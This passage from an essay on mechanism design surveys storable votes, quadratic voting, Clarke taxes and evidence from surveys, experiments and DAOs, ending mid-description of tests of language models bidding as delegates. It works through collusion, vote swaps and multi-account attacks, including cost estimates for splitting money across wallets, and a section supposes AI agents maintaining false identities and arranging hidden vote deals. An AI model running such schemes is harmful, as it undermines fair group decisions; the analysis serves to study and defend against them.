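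The theory also gives the size of the benefit. Let K be the number of proposals and θ the weight of the bonus vote compared with an ordinary one. Let m be a voter's average intensity over all proposals, and M her average intensity on whichever proposal she cares about most. Compared with majority voting, the scheme multiplies a voter's expected gain over random decisions by

(Km + θM) / (m(K + θ)).

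Suppose there are four proposals, the bonus vote counts the same as an ordinary vote, and intensities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then the average intensity behind an ordinary vote, m, is 0.5, and the average behind the bonus vote, M, is 0.8. The ratio is 2.8/2.5 = 1.12, so the bonus vote raises the average intensity behind a vote by 12%, from 0.5 to 0.56.

This formula assumes that nobody knows in advance which side will be more popular, and that supporters and opponents feel equally strongly on average. Under those assumptions, storable votes beat majority voting whenever people care more about some proposals than others. Storable votes do not always produce the efficient decision, but the organizer doesn't need to know anything about members' preferences.

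### Linked decisions

A group that makes many similar decisions can aim for better outcomes than a group that makes only one. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with two people choosing between two options. Each person's value for the second option over the first is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. They want to choose the option with the larger total value.

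With a single decision, both would claim to care at level 2. The best honest rule that treats the people equally and the options equally is to vote and toss a coin if they disagree. This achieves about 86% of the possible gain over random choice. It falls short because, in a quarter of cases, the two disagree and one cares twice as much as the other, but that person still loses half the time.

Now suppose the pair faces 100 such decisions at once. Each person must report −2 on exactly 25 of them, −1 on 25, 1 on 25 and 2 on 25. The delegate treats all the reports as true. Chloe can no longer claim to care strongly about everything. She could still swap two labels, calling a mild preference strong and a strong one mild, but that would shift her influence from a decision she cares about more to one she cares about less.

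Jackson and Sonnenschein extend this argument to any rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would raise some members' expected value without lowering others'. The quotas fix how often Chloe makes each report. If the other members' reports follow no pattern across the decisions, they can expect the same value even if Chloe swaps labels. So if a swap helped Chloe, the group could have built it into the rule and made her better off without making anyone else worse off, and the original rule would not have been efficient.

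Quotas sometimes force a member to lie. If Chloe's value is 2 in 30 of the 100 decisions, she must report something else in at least five of them. The share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. With four equally likely values, it averages about 32% for 4 decisions, 7% for 100 and 0.7% for 10,000. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original definition of approximate honesty, but the theorem still holds and the share of lies approaches zero.

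As the number of decisions grows, members' average payoffs approach the target in every equilibrium. A member can also secure nearly that much by being as honest as the quotas allow, whatever the others do. In groups of three or more, this requires the delegate to look for suspicious patterns in members' reports and replace some reports with random ones.

The method also gets around Myerson and Satterthwaite's result that a buyer and a seller cannot always make every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. If they negotiate over many items at once, quotas stop the seller from claiming that every item is precious and the buyer from claiming that every item is nearly worthless. Because a seller who happens to value every item highly could lose from the arrangement, Jackson and Sonnenschein let either side reject the whole package after seeing the results. They prove that the share of correct decisions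 still approaches 100% as the number of items grows.

The quotas have to match how members' values are really distributed. If Chloe feels strongly about half the issues but the quota lets her say so for only a quarter, she will have to lie no matter how many decisions the group adds. A delegate could estimate quotas from past reports, but members could then manipulate their reports, as they could under the expected-externality mechanism. The theorem also assumes that each member's values are independent from one decision to the next, which would be false if, for example, several decisions affected the same woodland.

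The quotas don't solve the problem of comparing how much different members care, either. If the delegate already knows that Chloe usually has ten times as much at stake as Ana, it can weight Chloe's reports accordingly. But it can't learn this from the reports, because the quotas fix how often each member can claim to care strongly.

### Fixed budgets with quadratic prices

Voice credits with quadratic prices need no such quotas. Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested giving voters a fixed number of credits to spread over several yes-or-no referendums. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a version for one election with several options, in which the sum of the squares of a member's votes for and against the options may not exceed her budget.

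Georgescu and colleagues argue that results for quadratic voting with money carry over to voting with credits in large groups, where payments are tiny anyway. But with money, members who care little spend less than members who care a lot, because they can keep what they don't spend. Credits that members can use in only one election are worthless afterwards, so everyone has reason to spend them all. The total number of votes then no longer reflects how much is at stake.

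The paper also proves that a member may gain by supporting another option more strongly than her favourite. Suppose Chloe would most like to keep all of the woodland, but the real contest is between keeping half and keeping none. With 100 credits, she does better by buying seven votes for keeping half and seven against keeping none than by spending any credits on her favourite.

Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, proposes charging members tokens for the harm their influence does to others, much as the Clarke tax charges them money. Software searches for a better group decision step by step, giving each member's values a weight and charging tokens at every step. Each member has a fixed budget, and her own algorithm raises or lowers her weight to get the most out of it. If the process settles, every member has either got what she most wants or spent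 all her tokens.

Braverman proves that honesty is then nearly optimal. If a member could have gained at most ε by adjusting her weights differently, lying about her values could gain her at most 2ε, given the choices the procedure offers her. There is no general proof that the process settles, but members can check afterwards whether it did. The paper leaves most of the analysis of voting to later work.

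### What members can still gain by strategy

How a member should spend her credits depends on both what she cares about and where her votes are likely to change the result. If uₖ is how much she cares about issue k, and pₖ is the chance that one more vote changes the result on that issue, her votes on it should be proportional to pₖuₖ rather than to uₖ alone.

Suppose Chloe has $400 at stake in the woodland decision and $300 in the road decision, and thinks that each vote she casts has a 1% chance of changing the first and a 4% chance of changing the second. She does best to spend 10 credits on the woodland and 90 on the road. If the chances were equal, she would do best to spend 64 and 36. A delegate that took her votes as a measure of her priorities would wrongly conclude that the road matters to her three times as much as the woodland.

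This may do little harm to the decisions, because if everyone agrees that the road vote is close, its supporters and opponents both move credits towards it. But the ballots become a poor guide to members' exchange rates, which matters if the delegate wants to use those rates in later bargaining.

Decisions can suffer when members disagree about which votes are close. If supporters of the woodland consider it safe and save their credits, a few opponents who know it isn't safe can win by spending few credits. Good information about how others will vote is therefore valuable. Georgescu and colleagues prove that, given this information, a computer can efficiently check whether any member could do better by changing her ballot.

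Whoever sets the agenda also has considerable power. Suppose someone adds a proposal to close the local school, which would cost Chloe $1,200. If each vote is equally likely to matter on all three issues, she now buys about nine votes on the school, two on the road and three on the woodland, down from eight, even though she cares about the woodland as much as before. An opponent could propose closing the school just to drain her credits. Removing issues also changes the result. If the woodland is the only issue, everyone spends all their credits on it, and the outcome is the same as under majority rule.

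If members can save credits for later decisions, they also have to guess what will come up. In a version of Jackson and Sonnenschein's method that runs over time, members who have used up their quota of strong claims cannot make any more. The method still works if there are enough decisions and members care almost as much about later ones as about earlier ones.

### Whether credits measure intensity better than rating scales

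A survey can test whether credits help people express how much they care, even if the answers decide nothing. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, asked 3,551 American adults about ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods:

- A standard rating scale, from strong opposition to strong support.
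- The same scale, followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally.
- A budget of 100 credits for buying votes for or against the policies, at quadratic prices.

On the standard scale, answers about gun control bunched at strong support. Some respondents may have cared deeply, while others may only have been repeating their party's position. Their answers spread out when they voted with credits, because buying votes to show party loyalty left fewer credits for the issues they cared about.

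To test whether the extra detail predicted behavior, Cavaillé and colleagues told participants that forty of them would each win $100 in a lottery. Participants decided in advance how much of the prize they would donate to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Votes bought with credits predicted these donations significantly better than the standard scale did. For gun control, moving from one end of the response range to the other was associated with a change in donations that was 0.59 standard deviations larger with credits than with the standard scale.

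Four months later, 1,569 participants returned for further tasks. They could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, or change how much they gave to a person who had donated to particular causes. On all four measures, the link between answers and behavior was at least twice as strong for credits as for the standard scale. Adding the importance question to the scale strengthened the link by at most 50%. These samples were smaller, and the difference between credits and the scale with the importance question was not statistically significant.

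Votes bought with credits also helped distinguish people who would benefit from a policy from those who would not, whereas answers on the standard scale gave little indication of this.

The method required participants to watch a 90-second explanatory video, and Cavaillé and colleagues lost 10% of its data, compared with 4% for the other methods. They note that *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and Slavin, 2017), an earlier comparison with rating scales, found no such difference. They also warn that two people who each spend nine credits on an issue do not necessarily care about it equally.

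This is good evidence that credits capture intensity more finely, because people donated money they might have won. It is weaker evidence that people would spend credits honestly in a binding vote. The survey answers changed no policy, so participants had nothing to gain by saving credits for close contests.

### What happens when votes have consequences

Casella and Sanchez ran an experiment that was closer to a real vote. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four measures that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Participants first voted on each measure and divided 100 points among the four according to importance. About half then received one bonus vote, and the rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting. For each measure that passed, the researchers promised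 $250 to an organisation supporting it.

In the simplified version, participants could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2. These weights are close to the 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2 that quadratic voting would give if four credits were split equally among the votes.

Neither system changed the result of majority voting on any of the four measures. To see how often they might, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group of participants. They compared the results under four assumptions about how people vote, including that they vote as the participants actually did. The table gives averages over the four assumptions, with welfare measured by the importance points:

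| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Participants after data cleaning | 306 | 313 |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the possible gain over random decisions | 85% | 98% |
| The same share under majority voting | 71% | 94% |

Storable votes appear to improve more on majority voting mainly because majority voting did worse in that group, leaving more room for improvement. When Casella and Sanchez combined the two groups, the shares were 97% for quadratic voting, 94% for storable votes and 89% for majority voting. None of the differences in welfare was statistically significant. Quadratic voting and storable votes also reduced inequality in how often people won on the issues that mattered to them.

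When the simulated voters behaved as the participants had, welfare fell in 28% of the simulations where a minority won under storable votes, and in 36% under quadratic voting. With storable votes, the losses came mainly from the immigration measure. Most of the bonus votes cast on that measure were against it, although its supporters had given it more importance points.

People also concentrated their votes more than they should have. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heaviest vote, but only 24% should have, based on the importance points. Casella and Sanchez found that the system worked better if everyone also cast an ordinary vote on each measure, which limits the damage from overweighting one issue.

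Most participants followed their stated priorities. In the storable-votes group, 74% put the bonus vote on the measure they had given the most points. In a statistical model that allowed for people who targeted the closest contest, priorities were the main influence on votes, though there was also a good deal of randomness. This is encouraging, but the points are an imperfect test of honesty because participants had no financial reason to allocate them accurately. Everyone also had the same number of points, so the study could not detect the harm done when one person has ten times as much at stake as another.

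Laboratory experiments can test honesty more directly, because the experimenter sets the stakes. In Casella, Gelman and Palfrey's test of storable votes, participants cast more votes when they had more at stake, but not in the numbers that equilibrium theory predicts. The decisions were still almost as efficient as the theory predicted. Such a system may therefore help even when people don't work out the best strategy, at least if the others don't either.

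Politicians have also used voice credits. In 2019 the Democratic caucus in the Colorado House of Representatives had $40 million to allocate and requests for $120 million, so it used credits with quadratic prices to choose among proposals. Eguia and colleagues cite this as an example of growing practical interest. The votes had real consequences, but the totals alone cannot show whether legislators spent their credits honestly. Someone who put few credits on a popular bill might have cared little about it, or might have expected it to win anyway.

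### A vote on how AI should behave

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, presented in 2025, Sharma, Potter and colleagues applied quadratic voting to the behavior of an AI model. They recruited 114 Americans and showed them how GPT-4 had interpreted a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed it with an AI system and then with each other on a platform called Inclusive.AI. They then voted on whether the model should stay as it was, give more specific facts, include a way for users to give feedback, or analyze the speakers' emotions.

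The researchers compared quadratic voting with weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. In half the groups everyone had equal voting power, and in the others a fifth of the participants held 80% of the tokens. On average, participants in all four conditions gave the largest share of their tokens to more specific facts, followed by emotions, feedback and leaving the model unchanged.

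The voting rules made more difference to how people felt about the process. People were more confident that the vote would not produce an unexpected outcome with either quadratic voting or equal power. Equal power also made the process seem more politically equal. Overall satisfaction was similar in every condition, at about 4 out of 5.

Sharma and colleagues measured what participants thought of the process, not whether they reported their preferences honestly. The vote covered only one question, so participants had nothing else to spend their tokens on, and someone who barely cared about AI had as much reason to spend them all as someone who cared a great deal. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the result, and people who expect a vote to change nothing have little reason to vote strategically.

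## Collusion and false identities

A strategy-proof mechanism protects a group against one member who lies alone and under one name. It does not protect against collusion, in which several people coordinate their reports, or against false identities, in which one person takes part as several. Both let people gain influence without paying the full price for it.

### Two ways to beat the Clarke tax

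In the woodland deal, Chloe reports −40. If Ana and Ben honestly report +30 and +20, they pay Clarke taxes of $20 and $10. If they instead agree to report +100 each, the other reports add up to +60 when the delegate leaves out either of them, so neither is pivotal and neither pays.

If Chloe's loss is $40, the group makes the same decision as before but collects less tax. If her loss is $90, the group should reject the deal, but the two false reports lead it to accept. Ana and Ben still pay no tax, and the three members together lose $40. Neither conspirator has a reason to back out. Once Ben has reported +100, Ana gets the deal free of tax whether she reports +100 or her true +30.

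Chloe can play a similar trick alone. Suppose she joins under two names and reports −60 from each account. The reports now total −70, so the group rejects the deal. Removing just one of her accounts would still leave a total of −10, so neither is pivotal. Chloe avoids a $40 loss without paying anything, and Ana and Ben lose the $50 they would have gained.

If both attacks happen at once, the reports total +80, the group accepts the deal, and Ana and Ben owe $20 each. They would have done better to report +200. The Clarke tax was meant to stop members from outbidding each other with ever larger numbers, but two people on each side are enough to restart this outbidding.

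### What extra accounts buy under quadratic voting

When votes cost the square of their number, Chloe paid $16 for four votes and lost to Ana and Ben's five. With two accounts, she can spend $8 from each. Each account casts √8 ≈ 2.83 votes, for a total of 5.66, and she wins.

In general, someone who spreads m dollars evenly over k accounts casts

k × √(m/k) = √k × √m

votes. This is √k times as many as one account would cast for the same money, so a hundred accounts give ten times the votes. An even split is best because each further vote from the same account costs more than the last.

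Chloe's second account also collects a share of the refunds, so she gets back $14 of the $16 she paid. She ends up $2 behind, compared with $49.50 when she voted honestly.

She may spend more than $16. If each vote is still worth $8 to her, she will buy four with each account, or eight in all. With k accounts, a voter who can afford it buys k times as many votes.

False accounts do even more damage when the group hands out voice credits, because every account comes with a new budget. If each account gets 100 credits and Chloe spends them all on the woodland, a second account raises her votes from 10 to 20. With k accounts, her influence grows in proportion to k, rather than √k as it would if she split a fixed budget among them.

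### How many conspirators it takes

Weyl distinguishes two reasons why people who collude under quadratic voting buy more influence than they would alone. The first is that they share the cost. Ana bought three votes and Ben bought two, for a total of $13. Buying two and a half each would have cost $12.50, saving them money without changing the vote total.

Second, coalition members count each other's gains. A vote worth $6 to Ana and $4 to Ben is worth $10 to the pair. If they still expect every vote to make the same difference, each buys five votes, and their total doubles from five to ten. A coalition of M people buys M times as many votes per dollar at stake as its members would separately, and this is what can lead to a bad decision.

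The danger is greatest when a large group clearly stands to gain from a proposal and a few people stand to lose heavily. In the earlier example, where nobody can lose more than $50, one person would have to spend $50 to overturn the result. Two people can do it with about 3.5 votes each, for $25 in total, so any pair whose losses add up to more than $25 has a reason to try, and a large group contains many such pairs.

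Weyl calibrated the worst case to the California referendum on same-sex marriage, assuming that the people with the most at stake on one side collude and nobody else suspects it. Under quadratic voting, three to seven people would be enough to do serious harm in an electorate of that size. Two are enough under the Clarke tax or the expected-externality mechanism, so quadratic voting is hardly safer in this worst case.

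Collusion defeats the expected-externality mechanism for a slightly different reason than it defeats the Clarke tax. Suppose a group of 1,000 stands to gain $10,000 in total from a proposal, and two members each report a loss of $6,667. Either report alone would almost certainly leave the total positive, so the expected harm from each report, and therefore each member's fee, is close to zero, even though the two reports together block the proposal.

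Collusion is also harder under quadratic voting because colluders can gain by breaking their promises. Ana promised Ben that she would buy five votes, but each vote is worth only $6 to her, and her fourth and fifth cost $7 and $9. She is $4 better off if she stops at three. Under the Clarke tax, by contrast, she gained nothing by breaking her word.

Conspirators are less tempted to defect when they need each other to win. If one member of a pair has already bought half the votes needed to overturn a decision, the other would rather pay $12.50 for the other half than lose $40. Weyl finds that in this situation, defection offers no extra protection against collusion if there is a limit on how much anyone can lose. If losses have a long tail, as incomes do, the worst-case coalition in California would need nearly 100 people.

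Other voters' reactions also limit collusion. Those who suspect a conspiracy expect a closer result, so they buy more votes, and the conspirators then have to outspend them. Weyl estimates that a conspiracy would need about 1,000 people to do much damage if the electorate knew how likely collusion was. By colluding, the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage could raise expected inefficiency only from 0.058% to about 0.5%. Under the Clarke tax, knowing about a conspiracy would not help the other voters, because honest reporting is already their best response.

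The same reasoning applies to one person with many identities. Weyl estimates that someone in California would need one or two dozen identities to make a significant difference if nobody suspected fraud, and hundreds of thousands if voters partly expected it.

Weyl calls these calculations heuristic and did not prove them in full, though he is at least 90% confident in the results on collusion and fraud. The calculations also assume an electorate of millions, where a coalition large enough to matter would struggle to stay hidden. In a group of three, two friends can easily coordinate in private, and together they are already a majority.

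### Vote swaps

Members with different priorities can collude without any money changing hands. Suppose Ana cares only about getting a road built, Chloe cares only about saving the woodland, and each has 100 voice credits at quadratic prices. They could agree to spend 50 credits on each issue:

| | Votes for the road | Votes for the woodland |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 10 |
| Both keep the agreement | 14.1 | 14.1 |
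| Chloe breaks the agreement | 7.1 | 17.1 |

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that two voters with different priorities who swap votes each multiply the votes for their own priority by √2. The paper studies Optimism, a blockchain project that rewards useful work after the fact and used quadratic voting in its first funding round. Optimism's voters could not split their tokens among several accounts, but swapping votes had the same effect. By the same arithmetic, a ring of k members with k different priorities multiplies each member's votes by √k, just as k accounts would.

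Members can also gain from colluding when their differences are less extreme. Georgescu and colleagues describe two kinds of deal that leave every vote total unchanged and require no participant to spend more credits than before. In one, members on opposite sides of an issue cancel their votes. If Ana was going to cast eight votes for selling the woodland and Chloe eight against, both can cast none. The margin stays the same, and each has 64 credits to spend on other issues.

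In the other kind of collusion, members trade single votes. Suppose Chloe has eight votes on the woodland and two on the school, and Ben has two and eight. If each moves one vote from their main issue to the other, Chloe has seven and three, Ben has three and seven, and each uses 58 credits instead of 68. Georgescu and colleagues expect almost every real group to have opportunities for such trades, because members never have exactly the same priorities.

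People disagree about whether trading support is a problem. It is a large part of ordinary politics, and two minorities that back each other's causes may both get something they badly need. Weyl suggests that trading favours on committees may work a little like quadratic pricing, since each additional colleague is harder to win over than the last.

The objection is that the deal harms members outside it. Suppose the road and saving the woodland each face 12 opposing votes. Without a swap, Ana and Chloe both lose, 10 to 12. With a swap, both win, 14.1 to 12, although nobody's feelings about either issue have changed. Swaps favor people who know and trust each other, who may not be the people who care most.

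Persuasion differs from vote swapping because it changes what the voter believes. If Ana convinces Chloe that the road matters, Chloe votes for it because she now cares about it. If Chloe votes for it only as part of a swap, a delegate that used her ballot to estimate her exchange rate would wrongly conclude that she values the road as much as the woodland.

### Rules that make extra identities useless

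A rule is **false-name-proof** if nobody gains by taking part under additional names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara introduced the idea in 2004 for online auctions, where a bidder can easily open several email accounts. They showed that the VCG mechanism is not false-name-proof, and that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of items is always efficient.

They also found a condition under which VCG auctions are safe. Roughly, a new bidder must add less to the total surplus when more bidders are already present. The woodland deal violates the corresponding condition. Chloe's first account destroys a surplus of $50, and her second destroys nothing, because the first has already blocked the deal. The Clarke tax charges each account for the surplus it destroys when the other account is already present, so both pay zero.

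Voting rules without payments are more vulnerable to false identities. Under majority rule, anyone who can vote twice will want to. Under the median rule, Chloe can move the group's rate from 4 to 9 by submitting her 9 three times.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) gives a short argument that a rule with both properties must ignore duplicate ballots. Suppose the delegate receives a second ballot identical to Ana's. If Ana sent it herself, it must not help her, or she would have a reason to cheat. If it came from a new member who agrees with her, it must not hurt that member, or the new member would be better off not voting. The delegate cannot tell these cases apart, so the extra ballot must change nothing, and a thousand supporters count for no more than one.

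Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if members may have any strict ranking of the options, no such rule can treat the options alike without using chance. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) describes the rules that chance makes possible. Such a rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and adopts the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree. A vote of 99 to 1 between only two options is therefore decided by a coin toss.

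Wagman and Conitzer (2008) found, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, that a small cost for each extra vote helps a great deal. Suppose winning is worth $100 to every member and an extra vote costs $15, perhaps in time spent opening an account. Members then gain nothing by cheating as long as no single vote raises their side's chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points. The best rule therefore gives a side that leads by one vote a 65% chance of winning, by two 80%, by three 95%, and by four or more 100%. Large groups seldom split by fewer than four votes, so the majority almost always wins.

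The rule assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If winning is worth $1,000 to Chloe, raising her chance of winning by 15 percentage points is worth $150 to her, and she will pay $15 for it. To deter her, the delegate could raise a side's chances by only 1.5 points per vote, so a side would need a lead of 34 votes to be sure of winning.

The repair also fails when voters collude. If the vote is tied at two each, two supporters of the same option can each add a vote and together raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Each pays $15 for an expected gain of $30. Wagman and Conitzer designed a rule that withstands coalitions of this kind, but it often lets the minority win. If an extra vote costs a tenth of what winning is worth, and between a third and two thirds of members tend to favour each option, the minority wins at least 40% of the time in a very large group.

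### When accounts are cheap

Quadratic voting is a concave rule, meaning that each additional dollar buys less influence than the last. Some designers have hoped that concave rules could restrain rich voters in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared funds on a blockchain and usually give members one vote per token. But anyone can open a new blockchain account, or wallet, for a small fee.

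Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that splitting money among wallets makes influence roughly proportional to money again, whichever concave rule the organisation uses. For quadratic voting, suppose every account costs c dollars to open and use. If Chloe puts x dollars of votes in each, then a dollar of her total spending buys

√x / (x + c)

votes. This is largest when x = c, so she should spend as much on votes in each account as the account itself costs. A budget of a dollars then buys a/(2√c) votes.

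If accounts cost $1, Chloe could spend $16 on eight accounts with one vote each, twice as many votes as she could buy honestly. With $160 she could get 80 votes, while an honest voter with a free account would get fewer than 13. Raising the cost of an account to $4 would halve Chloe's votes, but they would still grow in proportion to her budget.

Bennett and colleagues then estimated the cost of an attack from the ten most recent completed votes in each of five DAOs. On Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, matching everyone else's voting power would cost about $303 million on average at one vote per token, but only about $75,000 under quadratic voting if the money were spread over many wallets. The same $75,000 in a single wallet would give only 0.38% of the votes needed. Rules that restrain large holders more sharply than quadratic voting were even cheaper to attack.

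These estimates assume that the other voters do not react. A visible attack might bring out more of them, as in Weyl's analysis, but they would have to overcome a more than thousandfold advantage. The rule reduces the influence of rich people only if they follow it and keep their holdings in a single wallet.

### Checking who is a member

The most direct defence against false identities is to limit each person to one account. This is easy for a housing cooperative or a village association, because it already has a list of members. Open online communities have to rely on proof of personhood, systems that try to issue one credential per person. Worldcoin does this with biometric scans, BrightID with networks of acquaintances, and Gitcoin Passport with evidence collected from other accounts.

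Bennett and colleagues point to three drawbacks of identity verification. People give up some privacy, those who cannot or will not enrol lose their vote, and attackers can buy credentials from people who did enrol. The last drawback limits how high the stakes of a vote can safely be. If a verified identity sells for $50 and an attacker needs 1,000 of them, a decision worth more than $50,000 to the attacker is at risk.

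Other barriers are weaker. A deposit for each account, or a rule that counts only tokens held for several months, deters people who act on impulse, but a patient attacker can prepare in advance. Fees that rise with each extra account would work in principle, but charging them requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, assume that a designer can only limit false names, for example with CAPTCHA puzzles. They look for methods that make the right outcome likely and allow a statistical check on whether the group reached it.

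Bennett and colleagues favour combining rules. A proposal might have to pass both a quadratic vote and an ordinary vote by tokens, so that false accounts alone could not carry it, or it might need the support of a minimum number of verified people. The first arrangement protects the treasury but lets the largest token holders veto anything, a power quadratic voting was supposed to reduce.

None of this prevents collusion. When an attacker pays verified people for their votes, every identity is genuine.

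### Ballots that nobody can prove

A vote buyer wants evidence that the seller voted as agreed. A secret ballot prevents this if voters cannot prove how they voted, even when they want to. Chloe could then promise Ana a swap but spend all her credits on the woodland, and Ana could not show that Chloe had cheated.

Park and Rivest explain in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting* that quadratic voting needs more secrecy than an ordinary election. Suppose the organisers publish how much each person spent, without names or choices. A vote buyer could tell a supporter to spend exactly $42.13 and then look for that number in the list. The list would not show which side the money went to, but the buyer can get around this by choosing people who already agree with him and would otherwise have spent less.

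If v votes cost v² cents, $42.13 buys about 65 votes. A buyer who recruits two people to spend that much each, and reimburses them in full, gets about 130 votes for $84.26. Casting the same votes alone would cost him $168.52. The organisers should therefore publish only the vote totals and the total revenue.

Park and Rivest use wax to illustrate how quadratic voting could keep individual votes secret. A voter pays v² in cash for a block of mass v and drops it into one of two opaque containers. The organisers melt the wax in each container before weighing it, so no trace of the individual blocks remains. For real elections, Park and Rivest propose encryption that lets anyone check the total without learning the individual votes. They leave open the problem of voters who pool their money, and warn against ignoring it when the stakes are high.

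Secret voting works best against collusion among strangers. Friends often keep promises that nobody can check, and members of a small group may be able to tell from the totals who broke an agreement. If Ana and Chloe are the only supporters of the road and it gets 7 votes instead of 14, Ana knows that Chloe broke theirs. Weyl suggests outlawing collusion and rewarding people who report it, which may help more in a large electorate than in a community whose members must keep living together.

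### Discounting votes that move together

A delegate can also treat accounts that usually vote alike as partly the same person. In one simple version, it divides the votes of k equally sized accounts by

√(1 + (k − 1)r),

where r measures how closely their past votes agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. If Chloe's two accounts have always voted alike, the delegate divides their 5.66 votes by √2 and gets 4, the number she could have bought with one account. The discount works equally well against a stable coalition, and it does not require anyone's passport.

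Honest people also agree with each other. Suppose Ana and Ben have voted alike for years because they want the same things. The delegate would cut their five votes to about 3.5, and Chloe's four honest votes would block a deal that the group should accept. The discount falls hardest on members of close communities, whose views are similar for good reasons. Chloe could also manipulate the discount by making her accounts disagree on issues she does not care about, or by copying Ana's votes on minor matters so that the delegate mistakes the two of them for allies and discounts Ana's vote on something important.

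Automated detection has the same difficulty. DuPont (2024), in *New Online Communities*, trained a neural network on votes from Snapshot, a platform that many DAOs use, to find accounts with similar behaviour. Merging the suspected duplicates shrank the network of voters by 2–5%. That figure is based on predicted duplicates, and similar votes alone don't show whether two accounts belong to one person or to two people who agree.

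Discounts also conflict with secrecy, because calculating them requires someone to see individual ballots. A delegate could keep the ballots to itself and publish only the totals, but members would have to trust a calculation they could not check.

### When members have AI agents

AI agents can already hold blockchain accounts and vote. *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey by Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), found that only two of 13 technical standards written specifically for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain were final. Most of the standards for identifying agents are still drafts, so a delegate has no agreed way to tell which agents act for the same person.

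Agents reduce the labor of maintaining false identities, which account fees do not capture. They can cheaply keep hundreds of accounts active for months and give each a believable history of its own, which weakens both waiting periods and correlation discounts. A group that lets agents vote should therefore attach votes to verified people, regardless of how many agents each person uses.

Agents would also make collusion easier to arrange. Members rarely notice when a chain of swaps among five of them would benefit all five, but their agents could compare priorities and find one in seconds. Weyl's reassuring figures assume that a conspiracy of 100 or 1,000 people would be hard to organise and conceal, which may not be true of 1,000 agents. The other members' agents could watch for such deals and buy more votes in response, which would help under quadratic voting but not under the Clarke tax.

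Secret ballots may lose the most effectiveness when agents vote. They discourage deals because people cannot prove afterwards how they voted, but an agent might be able to prove beforehand how it will vote, by revealing its instructions or committing to a program that the other side can inspect. A delegate can weaken such promises by letting members privately replace their ballots at any time before the deadline, which makes an earlier ballot weak evidence of the final one. This works only if members can reach the delegate without going through the agent that made the deal.

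## Whether members should be honest with an AI delegate

A member has no reason to lie to a personal AI agent that reports to the mechanism for her and gets her the best result it can. But if a single delegate hears from everyone and acts for the whole group, she has a reason to exaggerate how much she cares, unless payments remove that reason.

### Honesty with a personal agent

Suppose the woodland deal would cost Chloe $60 and bring Ana and Ben a combined $50. Under the Clarke tax, she should report a loss of $60, block the deal and pay $50. But her agent assumes that people overstate their losses, so it reports half of what she tells it. If she tells it $60, it reports $30, the deal goes through and she loses $60. If she tells it $120, it reports $60, and she blocks the deal and pays $50. She therefore saves $10 by lying to her agent, even though the mechanism is strategy-proof.

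Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general formula for this gain. Let a(t) be the action the agent takes when its user reports t, let θ be her true value, and let U be her expected payoff. The most she can gain by lying is

max over t of U(a(t)) − U(a(θ)).

The most a member can gain from a false report equals the agent's shortfall, which is the gap in value to her between the best action any report could have produced and the action an honest report produces. The two are equal almost by definition, because a false report can help her only by steering the agent to a better action. The formula is still useful because she can use it to check whether to be honest. Honesty is her best choice exactly when an honest report already leads the agent to the best action she could have got it to take.

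An agent can give Chloe no reason to lie without being a good agent. If it abstains from every vote, for example, she has no reason to lie because nothing she says changes what it does.

Auctions show how the shortfall depends on the rules. Suppose an item is worth $60 to Chloe, her only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and her agent bids whatever value she reports.

| Chloe reports | Expected gain if the winner pays the second-highest bid | Expected gain if the winner pays their own bid |
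|---|---|---|
| 15 | $7.88 | $6.75 |
| 30 | $13.50 | **$9.00** |
| 45 | $16.88 | $6.75 |
| 60 (honest) | **$18.00** | $0.00 |
| 75 | $16.88 | −$11.25 |

In the second-price auction, the honest report produces the best bid, so the shortfall is zero. In the first-price auction, an honest report earns her nothing, because whenever she wins she pays $60 for something worth $60. Reporting 30 earns her $9 on average, so the shortfall is $9.

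The result reverses if Chloe's agent bids half of whatever she reports. Honesty is then best in the first-price auction, because the agent bids 30, which is her best bid. In the second-price auction, she should report 120 so that the agent bids 60, which raises her expected gain from $13.50 to $18. Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) reports a similar reversal for agents that learn to bid over many auctions. Users of those agents do best to be honest in first-price auctions and to lie in second-price ones. A member therefore needs to know how her agent bids as well as the rules of the auction.

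### Tests on language models

Dube measured the shortfall for 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The models had instructions to maximise the client's expected surplus, which required bidding half the client's true value. Without telling the models, Dube then applied a spending rule that kept only 40% of any part of a bid above 40.

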